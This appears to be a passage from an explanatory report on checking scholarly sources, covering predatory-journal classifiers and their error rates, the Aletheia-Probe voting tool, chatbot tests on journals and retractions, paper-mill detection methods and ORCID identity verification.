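Acuña describes three groups of features to Beadle, in *AI Helps Spot 1,000 “Questionable” Journals*:

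- **The website's content and appearance.** The program checks whether the site has the pages it should have and looks professional. It also collects the names on the editorial board and looks for them in databases of researchers.
- **The website's code.** Some companies create journals in bulk with the same software, so a new site may share its code with one that DOAJ has already removed.
- **Publication and citation patterns.** These include how often authors cite themselves, how many citations come from the same journal or institution, and who the authors are.

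The board lookup checks whether the editors exist, but it can't show that they agreed to serve. Even people find that hard to establish. *Potential predatory and legitimate biomedical journals*, which compares the two, calls it "quite subjective" to judge whether listed editors are real people with real ties to the journal.

A journal's appearance is becoming a less useful sign of its quality. *Journal indexation and predatory publishing* points out that poor English and crude websites used to give questionable journals away, but generative AI can now produce polished sites and convincing policy documents. Citation patterns are harder to fake because they depend on what hundreds of authors have published. University of Colorado Boulder's *New AI tool identifies 1,000 'questionable' scientific journals* (2025) reports that questionable journals published unusually many articles, and that their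 authors had more affiliations and cited themselves more. Their last-named authors, who are often the senior ones, also tended to have a low h-index. A researcher with an h-index of 10 has ten papers with at least ten citations each.

For the large-scale run, the researchers relied mainly on these patterns because many websites block automated visitors. Acuña says the reduced model did somewhat worse than the full one but well enough to use.

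### What the error rates mean

The model flagged 1,437 of the 15,191 journals it checked from Unpaywall, a directory of free research articles. According to Physics World's *Artificial intelligence could help detect ‘predatory’ journals*, the researchers concluded that 1,092 of the flags were right and 345 were wrong, and that the model had missed about 1,780 other questionable journals. The other figures in the table are calculated from these by subtraction.

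| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questionable journals | 1,092 | about 1,780 | about 2,870 |
| Sound journals | 345 | about 11,970 | about 12,320 |
| All journals | 1,437 | 13,754 | 15,191 |

Precision, the share of flags that are correct, is 1,092 / 1,437, or 76%. Recall, the share of questionable journals that the model flags, is 1,092 / 2,870, or about 38%. The model wrongly flags 345 of the 12,320 sound journals, or about 2.8%.

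Acuña told Beadle that the tool has a "false positive rate" of around 24%. His explanation makes clear that he means the share of flags that are wrong, 345 out of 1,437. In statistics, the term normally means the share of sound journals wrongly flagged. If the model had flagged 24% of sound journals, it would have raised nearly 3,000 false alarms, twice its total number of flags.

The low recall matters more to an assistant than the 24%. Most of the questionable journals in the run were not flagged, so the lack of a flag is weak evidence that a journal is sound. By these estimates, about 81% of all the journals in the run were sound, compared with 87% of those without a flag.

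All these numbers are estimates. The University of Colorado Boulder says experts reviewed a subset of the flags, and Lius says the total of over 1,000 correct flags comes from applying the model's accuracy on its training journals. This fits the figures, since 76% of 1,437 flags is 1,092. The estimates hold only if the model is as accurate on unfamiliar journals as on those DOAJ had judged, and only about 2,000 of the journals in the run were in DOAJ.

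This assumption failed badly for an earlier classifier. *An open automation system for predatory journal detection* presents a model that Chen and colleagues trained on the text of journal websites. On their own data, it scored 0.98 out of 1 on a measure that combines precision and recall. Teixeira da Silva and colleagues then tried it on the 50 leading business journals that the *Financial Times* uses to rank business schools. It labelled 44 of them "suspected predatory journals", according to Šamárek and Martinek. The sound journals in its training data came largely from DOAJ, so it may have learned to recognise typical open-access websites and treat anything else as suspect.

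### When questionable journals are rare

As with fabricated references, precision falls when the problem is rare. In the Unpaywall run, the estimates imply that about 19% of the journals were questionable. An assistant that searches a selective index such as PubMed's core collection will probably encounter a much smaller share.

Suppose only 2% of journals are questionable, and the model still flags 38% of those and 2.8% of sound journals. Out of 10,000 journals, it would correctly flag 76 of the 200 questionable ones and wrongly flag 274 of the 9,800 sound ones. Only 76 of its 350 flags would be right, so its precision would fall from 76% to 22%.

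Predatory journals can be even rarer among the references in scientific papers. Florath found that they accounted for about 0.05% of the references he could classify in recent arXiv papers. At that rate, fewer than one in a hundred of this classifier's flags would be correct. The real share might be higher, because the most cited journals are well known and the classifier may seldom flag them. But an assistant that ran it on every reference would still mostly flag sound journals.

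The user can set the probability above which the model flags a journal. Acuña compares a low threshold to airport security, which stops many innocent travellers to catch the few who are dangerous. A high threshold flags fewer sound journals but misses more questionable ones. A more promising approach is to run the model only where questionable journals are common, such as among unfamiliar journals that appear in no selective index.

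### A vote among 22 sources

Florath's open-source tool, Aletheia-Probe, looks a journal up in existing lists instead of learning to recognise bad journals. The version he tested checks 22 sources. Nine are lists of predatory journals, conferences or publishers, and a match counts as a vote for "predatory". Eight are lists of accepted journals, such as DOAJ, PubMed and Scopus, and a match counts as a vote for "legitimate". Three are databases whose records the tool analyses for patterns such as rapid growth, few citations or missing licence details, and the result can count as a vote either way. The last two, a list of hijacked journals and a database of retractions, don't add votes.

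Each vote has a confidence between 0 and 1. The tool adds up the confidences on each side and labels the journal "predatory" if the predatory side has the larger total and includes at least one of the nine lists. If the tool finds bad patterns but no match on a list, it labels the journal only "suspicious". If no source finds a confident match, it labels the journal "unknown".

Florath's worked example is the *Asian Journal of Chemistry*. Three sources count as "predatory" votes, each with a confidence of 0.95. They are Beall's List, the website Predatory Journals and a list from Algeria's research ministry. Scopus (0.95) and OpenAlex (0.55) count as "legitimate" votes. The totals are 2.85 for "predatory" and 1.50 for "legitimate". The output also counts a third "legitimate" vote without naming its source, but that vote could raise the total to at most 2.50. The verdict is therefore "predatory",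 with a warning that the sources disagree and advice to investigate further.

That warning matters here because the three lists may not be independent. If the Predatory Journals website took the entry from Beall's List, one person's opinion has counted twice. Without the duplicate, the totals would be much closer, at 1.90 and at least 1.50.

### What the vote found on arXiv

In spring 2026 Florath ran the tool on the reference files of 167,727 papers submitted to arXiv in 2025, which took nine and a half days. The papers cited 8.7 million references. The tool labelled 47.9% of them legitimate, 26.0% unknown, 1.1% suspicious and 0.025% predatory. Nearly all the rest were preprints, books and other works that it doesn't assess.

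The headline figure of 0.051% is the same 2,197 predatory references divided by the 4.3 million references for which the tool found a confident match. About one paper in 87 contains at least one of these predatory references. Florath describes the figures as estimates with no proven upper or lower bound. The "unknown" group is so large that the predatory count would double if just one in a thousand of its references were predatory.

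But the journals and conferences marked "unknown" are rarely obscure. Ten names account for 37% of the unknown references, and the most common include MNRAS, a leading astronomy journal, and NeurIPS, one of the main AI conferences. The tool hadn't recognised them because authors had abbreviated the names. Florath collected more than 170 ways of writing the name of one AI conference, AAAI. An assistant should spell out a journal's name and search again before telling a user that the journal is unknown.

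"Legitimate" is a weaker label than it sounds because it mostly means that a journal appears in a large index. Florath found that the tool classified as legitimate 67% of the journals that DOAJ had withdrawn for falling short of its standards and that were on none of the nine predatory lists. Zhuang and colleagues used journals withdrawn for such reasons as their examples of questionable journals, so the two systems would often disagree even if both worked perfectly. Either classification can be reasonable, because DOAJ also removes journals for lapses that few people would call predatory.

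### How far the lists agree

Florath tested how well other evidence supports each list of predatory journals by removing that list's vote and rerunning the decision. If the tool still classified a journal as predatory, other sources supported its listing.

| List | References matched | Still judged predatory without the list's vote |
|---|---|---|
| KSCIEN, publishers | 102 | 98.0% |
| Predatory Journals website | 121 | 94.2% |
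| Beall's List | 2,320 | 63.6% |
| KSCIEN, single journals | 2,202 | 61.9% |
| Algerian ministry | 4,125 | 19.8% |
| India, cloned journals (Group II) | 229 | 2.2% |
| KSCIEN, conferences | 53 | 0.0% |
| India, delisted journals (Group II) | 30 | 0.0% |
| India, cloned journals (Group I) | 7 | 0.0% |

The organisation KSCIEN publishes several such lists. The Indian lists come from the University Grants Commission, which sorts journals into two groups.

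A list may be right even when other sources flag only a low percentage of its matches. The two Indian lists of cloned journals, for example, name titles that also belong to genuine journals, so other sources will naturally rate those titles "legitimate". Beall's List and KSCIEN's list of single journals matched almost the same number of references, and at least one other source also flagged over 99% of each list's matches. This could mean that two groups of experts agree or that one list copied the other, so a high percentage doesn't prove that a list is right.

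The number of predatory references also depends on the choice of sources. It falls from 2,197 to 1,834 without the Algerian list and rises to 2,680 without Scopus. The voting rule matters even more. Requiring at least two "predatory" votes, whatever their confidence, raises the total to 13,396 because it ignores opposing votes, even though it sounds stricter than the tool's own rule.

An assistant therefore tells a user little by saying only "this journal is on a predatory list." It should also name the list, say how old the entry is, and say which other sources disagree.

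### The right name but the wrong journal

The Algerian list includes a *Journal of Scientific Computing*. Springer Nature publishes a well-known journal with the same title, which almost every index of mathematics includes. Florath found 1,719 references to it that matched the Algerian list and no other predatory list.

The list gives a web address that isn't Springer's. An archived copy of that site from February 2024 shows a *Journal of Scientific Computing* with the ISSN 1524-2560, while the Springer journal's ISSN is 0885-7474. Both numbers pass the check-digit test, but Florath couldn't find 1524-2560 in Crossref or OpenAlex, and he concludes that the site is a clone. The ministry was apparently right to warn authors about it, but a program that compares only names will wrongly flag the genuine journal as well.

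The references alone were enough to answer the question. About 73% gave the Springer journal's ISSN, and the rest had a DOI from Springer or Kluwer, the journal's earlier publisher. None gave the clone's ISSN.

The vote was also correct, because at least seven sources supported the genuine journal. If the Algerian list's vote had a confidence of 0.95, as it did against the *Asian Journal of Chemistry*, seven opposing votes would need to average only 0.14 to outweigh it. A small journal with a clone would be less safe. If its only support came from OpenAlex, with a confidence of 0.55, the single mistaken match would outweigh that support.

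Counting list matches without the vote would have led to a false conclusion about mathematics. Mathematics papers appeared to cite predatory journals about four times as often as the average arXiv paper, but this one journal accounted for 91% of the matches. Without it, mathematics fell below the average.

Other mix-ups did affect the verdicts. The tool originally labelled 2,723 references predatory. Florath compared the ISSN in each of these references with the tool's record of the journal that had received the predatory vote, and found that 534 (19.6%) didn't match. He removed the mistaken votes and recalculated, and got a final figure of 2,197.

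The true error rate could be higher, because half of the 2,723 references had no ISSN to compare. Among those that had one, 39% were mismatched. Florath could fully confirm the journal's identity for only 33 of the 2,197 references without a mismatch. However, a few of the mismatches were false, because a journal can have one ISSN for print and another for its online edition.

Most of the mistakes came from lists for which the tool stores no ISSN, such as Beall's. When an assistant finds a journal on one of these lists, it should follow the entry to the publisher or website it names and compare that with the paper's DOI record, to check that it is the same journal before considering its reputation.

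### Asking ChatGPT about a journal

Several researchers have asked a chatbot to judge journals. In 2023 Dadkhah and colleagues took a random sample of 100 journals and 50 publishers from Beall's List and asked ChatGPT about each by name. ChatGPT mistakenly recommended the journal or publisher in 28% of its answers. The sample included no sound journals, so the study couldn't measure how often ChatGPT wrongly condemns them.

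Al-Moghrabi, Abu Arqub and colleagues (2024), in *Can ChatGPT identify predatory biomedical and dental journals?*, found that ChatGPT correctly identified 92.5% of the predatory journals and 71% of the legitimate ones. They describe this as high accuracy, but failing to identify 29% of legitimate journals would cause a lot of trouble in practice. The figures in the table are based on the assumption that ChatGPT called those journals predatory.

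| Checker | Questionable journals caught | Sound journals wrongly flagged | Flags that are right if 19% of journals are questionable | Flags that are right if 2% are questionable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhuang and colleagues' classifier | 38% | 2.8% | 76% | 22% |
| ChatGPT in the 2024 test | 92.5% | 29% | 43% | 6% |

ChatGPT missed far fewer questionable journals than the classifier, but it wrongly flagged about ten times as many sound ones. The two tests used different journals and different definitions, so the comparison is rough.

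Both ChatGPT studies tested models that OpenAI has since replaced several times, but later chatbots still had trouble with hijacked medical journals in the 2025 test by Hegedűs and colleagues. *What do LLMs know about journal articles* points to a more basic problem for models that answer without searching the web, which is that they often can't identify a paper's journal and so can't take the journal's reputation into account. Even ChatGPT 4.1 could name the right journal for only a small majority of the year's most cited papers, and smaller models did worse.

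### Journals flagged by mistake

Some sound journals are more likely than others to look questionable. A new journal has few citations. A journal for young researchers has authors with a low h-index, and researchers in a small field have to cite themselves and each other. A journal run by volunteers may not have the money for a polished website or complete Crossref records. Zhuang and colleagues' model or Aletheia-Probe can count each of these features against a journal, but none of them shows bad faith.

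The ACL Anthology is a respected archive of research on computers and language, and none of its conferences or journals is on a predatory list. In Florath's results, Aletheia-Probe still labelled 19 of them "suspicious", including old or specialised conferences that modern indexes barely cover.

Journals outside Europe and North America face a greater risk of being wrongly flagged, for two reasons. Florath warned when he introduced the tool that the lists of accepted journals cover them less well, so they have fewer votes to outweigh a mistaken match. Questionable journals also recruit many of their authors in countries such as China, India and Iran, according to the University of Colorado Boulder, so a model trained on such journals could learn to treat authors' countries or institutions as a warning sign. Comparing false alarms by region would be an easy way to test whether Zhuang and colleagues'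 model does this, but the published totals don't break them down that way.

The usual reply is that a flag is only a prompt for a person to check the journal. Acuña says that "human professionals should do the final analysis", and his model reports which features led to each flag so that a reviewer can disagree. The workload is manageable, since Florath cites a review of 93 checklists for spotting predatory journals and most of the checklists took no more than five minutes to use. At that pace, one person could check all 1,437 flags in about 120 hours. But this would not catch the roughly 1,780 questionable journals that the model missed.

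It's also unclear how well people make this judgement. *Faculty knowledge and attitudes regarding predatory open access journals* describes a survey in which 172 academics were shown a predatory journal's website. Only 60% recognised it as predatory, while 15% thought it was legitimate and 25% weren't sure. Among medical faculty, just 44% recognised it. Trained reviewers probably do better, but none of the 93 checklists included data on how often two people using it reach the same answer.

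The reply works less well for AI assistants, because nobody reviews the decision when an assistant silently drops a flagged source. The user doesn't find out that the paper existed, and the journal's editors don't learn about its bad label. An assistant can avoid this by keeping the source, stating which list or feature raised the doubt, and looking for the same finding elsewhere. Florath is similarly careful with his own results. He publishes no list of journals or verdicts on individual papers, because so many of the matches are uncertain. He suggests that authors run the tool privately on their own references and check each match by hand.

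Acuña points out that a questionable journal can publish good research that hasn't been properly reviewed, so even a correct flag doesn't show that a paper is wrong. Byrne adds that some researchers choose such journals because they can't afford the fees elsewhere. She worries more about problematic journals that look fine and belong to reputable publishers. Aletheia-Probe would usually label those legitimate, because the big indexes include them.

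## Paper mills and retracted papers in genuine journals

Good evidence supports Byrne's worry about reputable publishers. A paper can have real authors at a real university, appear in a journal that every major index accepts, and still be a fraud that the authors bought. Looking up the names won't expose it. An assistant has to look for signs of fraud in the text, patterns across many papers, or a retraction, a journal's formal withdrawal of a published paper.

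### How a paper mill works

A paper mill is a business that produces fraudulent papers and sells authorship of them. Scancar, Byrne and colleagues (2026) describe the usual methods in *Machine learning based screening of potential paper mill publications in cancer research*. The mill writes from templates, changing only the technical terms in ready-made sentences. Buyers listed on the same paper may never have worked together, and the mill can charge them more for a journal with a higher impact factor. It may send one manuscript to several journals at once, and some mills bribe editors.

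Research on human genes suits this method. *Protection of the human gene research literature from contract cheating organizations* notes that scientists can plausibly study about 40,000 genes, alone or in combination, in many diseases and with the same common techniques. A mill can swap one gene for another, or stomach cancer for liver cancer, to produce another paper to sell.

Scancar and colleagues cite an estimate that 3% of papers in biology and medicine come from paper mills. GIJN, a network of investigative journalists, reports that the publisher Wiley has retracted more than 11,300 articles from its former Hindawi division and closed 19 of the division's journals.

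### Editors and brokers

Paper mills need journals that will accept their papers. In *The entities enabling scientific fraud at scale*, Richardson, Hong and colleagues (2025) looked for cooperative editors at PLOS ONE, a large journal that names the editor who handled each paper. It had published 276,956 articles and retracted 702. For each of 18,329 editors, the researchers calculated how many retractions to expect by chance, given how many papers the editor accepted each year and how often the journal retracted papers from that year. Twenty-two editors had significantly more than that. The researchers repeated the test with papers that had drawn comments on PubPeer, a website where readers report problems in published work. They also looked for authors whose papers went to the flagged editors unusually often.

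These tests identified 45 editors, or 0.25% of the total, who had handled 1.3% of the journal's articles but 30.2% of its retracted ones. By these figures, PLOS ONE has retracted about 6% of the articles they handled and 0.2% of the rest. Part of that gap is expected, because Richardson and colleagues selected many of the 45 for their retractions. But the links between the editors are harder to explain innocently. Members of one group, active from 2020 to 2023, sent most of their own submissions to each other. PLOS ONE has retracted more than half of the articles this group accepted, with almost identical notices about authorship, competing interests and peer review.

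Richardson and colleagues used archived web pages to follow ARDA, a broker that charges a fee to place papers and guarantees publication in the journals it lists. Its list grew from 14 journals in January 2018 to 86 in March 2024. Scopus covered 39 of the journals on ARDA's 2020 list and later dropped 13 of them, or a third, compared with 0.5% of all the journals it covered that year. In May 2021, ARDA removed a group of dropped journals from its site and replaced them with others. A journal that ARDA lists can therefore pass a reputation check because Scopus has not dropped it yet.

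Off-topic papers can be a better clue, and they are also common in hijacked journals. In five of the journals on ARDA's list, between 34% and 98.7% of the articles fell outside the journal's stated scope. An assistant can check for this by comparing a single paper with the journal's description of itself.

Richardson and colleagues also compiled a list of 32,786 suspected mill papers from several experts' collections. The yearly number of suspected papers doubled every 1.5 years, compared with every 3.3 years for retracted papers and every 15 years for all publications. The 1.5-year figure may overstate the growth, because people have been searching harder for such papers.

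### Tortured phrases

*Tortured phrases* (Cabanac, Labbé and Magazinov, 2021) describes papers that called artificial intelligence "counterfeit consciousness" and a deep neural network a "profound neural organization". The researchers named these substitutes for standard terms *tortured phrases*. The likely cause is software that replaces words with synonyms, which can hide copying from a plagiarism checker. The researchers found the first examples by chance, then searched for other papers that used them and collected more phrases from those papers.

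They searched for 30 such phrases in Dimensions, which indexes the full text of papers, and the results led them to *Microprocessors and Microsystems*, an established Elsevier journal. Its median time from submission to acceptance had fallen from 161 days in 2018–2020 to 25 days in early 2021, and blocks of papers had nearly the same submission, revision and acceptance dates. Many journals print these dates on each article, so an assistant can check them. But a quick acceptance alone is weak evidence. Richardson and colleagues found it less useful than retractions or PubPeer comments at PLOS ONE, which had once encouraged its editors to work fast.

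Cabanac and colleagues later built the Problematic Paper Screener, a public website that runs such searches automatically. The site's *Frequently Asked Questions* explain that a query can match three words anywhere within a five-word window, which catches versions with extra words in between. By early 2025 the Screener had found nearly 19,000 papers with at least five tortured phrases each, according to The Conversation's *Problematic Paper Screener*.

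Two or more tortured phrases in a paper are much harder to explain innocently than one. "Enormous information", for example, is a tortured version of "big data", but an author might also mean it literally. CNRS News reports that when the Screener tracked 550 phrases, at least 98% of the papers with two or more turned out on reassessment to be plagiarism.

The Screener covers only published papers in Dimensions and doesn't accept uploads, though anyone can look up a DOI in its results. In *Screening Articles for Tortured Phrases With a Regular Expressions–Based Detector*, Clausse, Cabanac and colleagues describe a program that needs only the text, which would suit an assistant better. It searches for the phrases on the Screener's list, which now has more than 7,000. On a set of Hindawi articles, the two systems agreed on 58% of the papers that either should have flagged. Of the first 200 results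 the researchers checked, 100 were correct, 48 were false alarms and 52 were misses. They trace the false alarms to the way Dimensions indexes and searches text, and the misses partly to the new program skipping tables, figures and references.

A fixed list of tortured phrases can't catch one that nobody has reported. *Detection of tortured phrases in scientific literature* (2024) used a language model to look for words that are unlikely in their context. This method found 87% of the tortured phrases, but only 61% of its flags were correct, so a specialist still had to check them. Tortured phrases may also become rarer in new papers, because mills can now use chatbots to rewrite text in normal English. Their absence from a paper published in 2026 is weak evidence that the paper is genuine.

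### Images, co-authors and email addresses

Mills also reuse pictures, such as photographs of cells, in papers that supposedly describe different experiments. Richardson and colleagues collected reports of this from PubPeer and linked any two papers that shared an image. The resulting network contained 2,213 papers and 4,188 links. Papers that shared images tended to come from the same publishers and years, which is consistent with mills producing them in batches. Journals had retracted only 34.1% of the papers in the network.

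An assistant can compare the images within one paper, but it needs a large collection of other papers to find an image that came from elsewhere. Looking up the paper on PubPeer is quicker and shows whether someone has already found a match. A duplicate isn't proof of fraud. Richardson and colleagues cite an earlier survey in which 3.8% of more than 20,000 articles contained inappropriately duplicated images. At least half of these cases looked deliberate, but the others may have been mistakes.

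Selling authorship can leave a pattern in author lists. Investigators map who has published together, then look for papers whose authors have no earlier links and work in unrelated fields or distant countries. Scancar and colleagues cite Abalkina's finding that one Russian mill sold authorship to more than 800 researchers at over 300 universities in at least 39 countries. An assistant could look up one paper's authors in OpenAlex, but genuine collaborators also have a first paper together, so the pattern is convincing only when it recurs across many papers. Common names also make authors hard to trace. Richardson and colleagues could identify only 8.8% of PLOS ONE's authors unambiguously.

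Commercial tools make such comparisons across large numbers of papers. The Papermill Alarm, from the company Clear Skies, combines several signals through network analysis, a method that banks use against fraud. According to Chemistry World, companies keep the details of these tools secret so that mills can't work around them. The secrecy also makes it hard for outsiders to measure how often the tools are wrong.

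An email address is easier to check. The assistant compares the part after the @ sign with the web domain of the author's institution. *Pub-Guard-LLM* (2025) includes a looser check in its prompt, which asks a language model whether a paper should be retracted and tells it to check that any address "conforms to institutional format". That would miss a fake address that looks academic. *Cell and developmental biology*, a journal editorial, lists misleading addresses that impersonate reputable institutions among the frauds its publisher faces. The assistant should therefore find the institution's real domain, for example through ROR. A free webmail address is a much weaker warning sign, because many honest researchers use one, especially if they expect to change jobs.

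### A classifier for titles and abstracts

If mills write from templates, their titles and abstracts should resemble each other. Scancar and colleagues trained BERT, a language model, on the titles and abstracts of cancer papers. Journals had retracted half of these papers as mill products. The model scores each sentence and averages the scores. In one test it caught 87% of the mill papers and wrongly flagged 4% of the sound ones. In a second test, with mill papers that image specialists had identified, it again caught 87% and wrongly flagged 1%.

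The model then flagged 261,245 of 2.65 million cancer papers, or 9.9%. Scancar and colleagues estimate that if a tenth of cancer papers come from mills, about 30% of the flags are wrong. If the share is 3%, the estimate for biology and medicine as a whole, the 4% error rate implies that about 60% are wrong.

The error rate on ordinary papers could be higher still. The researchers took their sound papers from four elite journals and from Nordic and Taiwanese institutions to avoid including undetected fraud, so very few came from ordinary Chinese research. The model flagged 36% of all Chinese cancer papers, perhaps partly because it had learned to recognise how Chinese scientists write.

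The mill papers that the model missed are weak evidence that it doesn't flag Chinese papers indiscriminately. Scancar and colleagues find them somewhat reassuring because authors in China wrote 90% of them, compared with 47% of all the papers in the tests. But half of the test papers were sound ones, mostly from other countries, so China must have accounted for roughly 90% of the mill papers too. The model therefore missed Chinese mill papers about as often as others. A better test would use ordinary Chinese papers that someone had verified as sound.

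Three journals are trying out the model on submissions, and people make the final decision. Many publishers also share screening tools through the STM Integrity Hub, which their trade association runs. According to STM (2026), the Hub combines 20 tools, screens 200,000 papers a month for more than 50 publishers and intercepts about 1,000 for suspected mill activity. That is 0.5% of the papers screened. According to GIJN, a study of 53,000 submissions to six publishers found suspect shares between 2% and 46% at different journals. The Hub may miss many mill papers, or publishers may count only the clearest cases as intercepted.

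One of the shared tools looks for manuscripts that authors have sent to several journals at once. It had found a duplication rate of 1% by May 2024, according to *A community driven boost for research integrity*. An assistant can't repeat this check, because the manuscripts are confidential.

| Signal | Can an assistant use it on a single paper? | Published accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Two or more tortured phrases | Yes, with the list of phrases | At least 98% of flagged papers confirmed |
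| Unlisted tortured phrases | Yes, with a language model | 87% found; 61% of flags right |
| Wording of title and abstract | Yes, for cancer research, with the trained model | 87% caught; 1–4% of sound papers flagged |
| Topic outside the journal's scope | Yes | – |
| Very fast acceptance | Yes, if the journal prints the dates | Weak marker at PLOS ONE |
| Email domain | Yes, with the institution's real domain | – |
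| Image from another paper | Only through PubPeer or a large image collection | – |
| Improbable co-authors | Only as a hint; needs many papers | – |
| Editor's record | No; needs the journal's whole output | – |
| Simultaneous submission | No; needs unpublished manuscripts | – |

### What models remember about retractions

Once a journal has retracted a paper, an assistant no longer needs these clues and only has to notice the retraction. In *Does ChatGPT Ignore Article Retractions and Other Reliability Concerns?*, Thelwall, Lehtisaari and colleagues (2025) tested whether a model would do this, using 217 articles that had attracted wide attention online. Journals had retracted most of them, and the rest had corrections, expressions of concern or serious public criticism. The researchers gave each title and abstract to GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, 30 times and asked it to rate the research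 on the United Kingdom's four-star scale for assessing universities.

None of the 6,510 reports mentioned a retraction, a correction or a relevant error. For 73% of the articles, the average rating was above three stars ("internationally excellent"). The model had no web search, and the researchers had removed labels such as "retracted" from the titles. They also accidentally submitted two articles with the retraction notice in place of the abstract, and these averaged 1.01 and 1.13 stars. So the model could use a retraction notice it was given, but it didn't recall one from training.

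Thelwall and colleagues then took 61 claims from retracted articles and asked the model ten times whether each was true. Of its answers, 44% were that the claim was true, 10% that it was consistent with research and 13% that it was partly true, so about two-thirds were at least partly positive. Only 1% were that the claim was false. One claim was that *Acinonyx kurteni* is the earliest known cheetah species. The only fossil of that species is a forgery, and the article was withdrawn in 2012.

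A claim in a retracted paper can still be true, so the two-thirds figure isn't an error rate. Journals also retract papers for plagiarism, duplicate publication or missing ethical approval, although the researchers tried to exclude papers retracted only for duplication or ethics. The study also doesn't compare these claims with claims from sound papers. The model's answers were more cautious on prominent health topics. They expressed doubt about five claims every time, and three of those concerned COVID-19.

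These questions didn't ask about retractions directly. Thelwall (April 2026) did so in *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?*, using three models that anyone can download and run offline. He tested them on 161 of the same articles, all retracted before October 2023, well before the models' training data ended. The best model identified 18% of them as retracted, and the three models combined identified only 22%. When a model reported a retraction, it usually got the details wrong, including the reason.

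Given titles and abstracts from journals in several fields, the models made only 28 false claims of retraction in almost 49,000 answers. Thelwall concludes that users can safely ignore a model's claim that a paper was retracted. Looking it up would be wiser, because if journals have retracted two papers in a thousand, his figures imply that about a third of these claims would be right.

One reason for the poor recall is that training data often contains the paper without the retraction. *Officially corrected errors persist in AI training data* (2026) searched peS2o, a large collection of research papers for training language models, for 38,422 papers that journals had retracted before December 2022, and found about a third of them. For 115 of 145 confirmed matches, nothing in the collection mentioned the retraction. Models also train on news and other web pages, where a famous retraction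 is more likely to appear.

Chatbots that can't reliably identify retracted papers may judge a paper by its author. Retraction Watch's *AI unreliable in identifying retracted research papers, says study* describes a test by Konradin Metze and colleagues, who gave 21 chatbots a list of 132 references and asked which had been retracted. The list contained 50 retracted and 50 sound papers by Joachim Boldt, a German researcher with a very large number of retractions, and 32 papers by other people called J. Boldt. On average, the chatbots found fewer than half of the retracted papers. They wrongly flagged almost 18% of Boldt's sound papers but only about 4.5% of the other authors' papers, seemingly because of Boldt's name alone.

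### Looking up a retraction

Crossref now distributes the Retraction Watch database, which records a paper's DOI, the type of notice and the reasons for it. An assistant can quickly search the database by DOI, but it should also search by title, because some journals give the retraction notice a separate DOI and an older copy of the paper may still be online without a warning.

*Officially corrected errors persist in AI training data* also shows that a lookup can identify most retracted papers. Its researchers randomly sampled 400 papers that journals had retracted at least two years earlier and looked them up in OpenAlex, which had 397 of them and marked 392 as retracted.

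| Method | Retracted papers recognised |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 70B, from memory | 19 of 161 (12%) |
| Gemma 3 27B, from memory | 25 of 161 (16%) |
| GPT OSS 120B, from memory | 29 of 161 (18%) |
| Lookup in OpenAlex | 392 of 400 (98%) |

The models were tested on the easier sample, since all 161 papers in it were famous. OpenAlex may do less well with retractions from the past few weeks.

Search tools don't necessarily check whether a paper has been retracted. In June 2025, MIT Technology Review asked four of them questions based on 21 retracted papers. Consensus cited 18 of the papers, Ai2 ScholarQA 17, Perplexity 11 and Elicit 5, all without mentioning the retractions. Consensus then added retraction data from several sources, including Retraction Watch, and in August it cited only five of the same papers. This is the most direct evidence that checking for retractions improves an assistant's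 answers, though the sample is small and the company may have made other changes over the summer.

Other tests found that the tools were uneven at flagging retractions. In *How should academic retrieval augmented generation (RAG) systems handle retracted works? (II)*, Tay turned the title of a well-known retracted paper into a question. Ai2 ScholarQA, Elicit's paper search and the "deep research" modes of general chatbots flagged the retraction, while scite, SciSpace and Undermind summarised the paper without a warning. In 2026, Labenbacher, Niederer and colleagues reported a test of nine free tools on 15 retracted articles. ChatGPT-5 did best, getting 8 of the 15 fully correct, and Consensus got none. So even a tool that has retraction data may not report it.

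*Dead Science Walking* (2026) proposes a score that would make such failures visible in benchmarks:

R = 1 − r / max(1, c)

Here c is the number of supporting citations in an answer, and r is the number of retracted papers it uses as support without a warning. An answer with five supporting citations, one of them to a retracted paper, scores 0.8. Because retractions are so rare, a tool with no safeguards might average 0.998 on ordinary questions, and the score is informative only on topics where fraud is common. An answer that cites nothing also gets full marks, so a benchmark would need to measure usefulness separately.

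An assistant should also check the reference list of any paper it relies on. By early 2025, the Screener's "Feet of Clay" detector had found more than 764,000 papers that cite retracted work. Most cite only a few such works, and some of the citations will predate the retraction or criticise the retracted work. About 5,000 articles cite at least five retracted papers, which is a much stronger reason for doubt. To check a single reference list, an assistant can use bibCheck, a free tool hosted by the French research institute Inist-CNRS that flags retracted and nonexistent references.

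A paper with no retraction notice may still come from a mill. Scancar and colleagues' model flagged more than 261,000 cancer papers as suspected mill products, but they found only 2,270 that journals had retracted and Retraction Watch had labelled as coming from mills. Even if 60% of the flags are wrong, that is only about one retraction for every 46 correctly flagged papers.

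## ORCID and the verification of researchers' identities

*Trusted Identity in Academic Publishing* (2024), a report from the publishers' trade association STM, says that most publishers ask for little more than a working email address before letting someone submit or review a paper. Paper mills and dishonest researchers exploit this by inventing people or impersonating real ones. ORCID, the nonprofit registry that issues researchers' identifiers, can make both harder. Its records are also a good starting point for an assistant checking who wrote a paper, as long as it looks at who entered each item.

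### Who fills in a record

Registering for an ORCID iD is free, takes a few minutes and requires a name and an email address. Shah, Bok and colleagues (2025) point out in *Identity Theft in AI Conference Peer Review* that ORCID doesn't verify anyone's identity or stop people from registering twice. The owner of an iD can add any employer, degree or publication to the record, which labels these entries as self-asserted.

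Only the owner of an ORCID record and ORCID's member organisations can add entries to it, and the organisations need the owner's permission. Universities add affiliations, publishers and repositories add works, and funders add grants. ORCID (2022) calls these organisations' entries "trust markers". The record shows a green tick and the source beside each one.

ORCID members agree to add only accurate data. A corrupt university could still vouch for an employee who doesn't exist, but STM notes that the record would show which university had done so, and ORCID could expel the university. Entries that researchers add themselves have weaker protection. Anyone can dispute a false entry, and ORCID can lock the record if its owner doesn't correct it, according to *How PIDs Demonstrate Identity* by ORCID staff members Shillum, Petro and Demeranville.

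An entry in an ORCID record can have a green tick even if nobody has checked the work. DataCite's *Why don’t my works have a trust marker in ORCID* describes two ways to add a paper that has a DataCite DOI. If a researcher has switched on automatic updates, DataCite adds any item whose description includes her iD, and the entry gets a tick. Items she adds herself through DataCite's search tool don't get one. So a forger could upload a paper to an archive that lets depositors type in iDs, enter his own, and receive a tick without anyone reading the paper. A tick from a journal that made its author sign in to ORCID is better evidence.

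A record can also show the domain of an email address the owner has confirmed, such as a university's, without revealing the full address. ORCID matches the domain to the institution's entry in ROR. ORCID introduced this in 2024 because fewer than 5% of owners make their email addresses public.

### How many entries are confirmed

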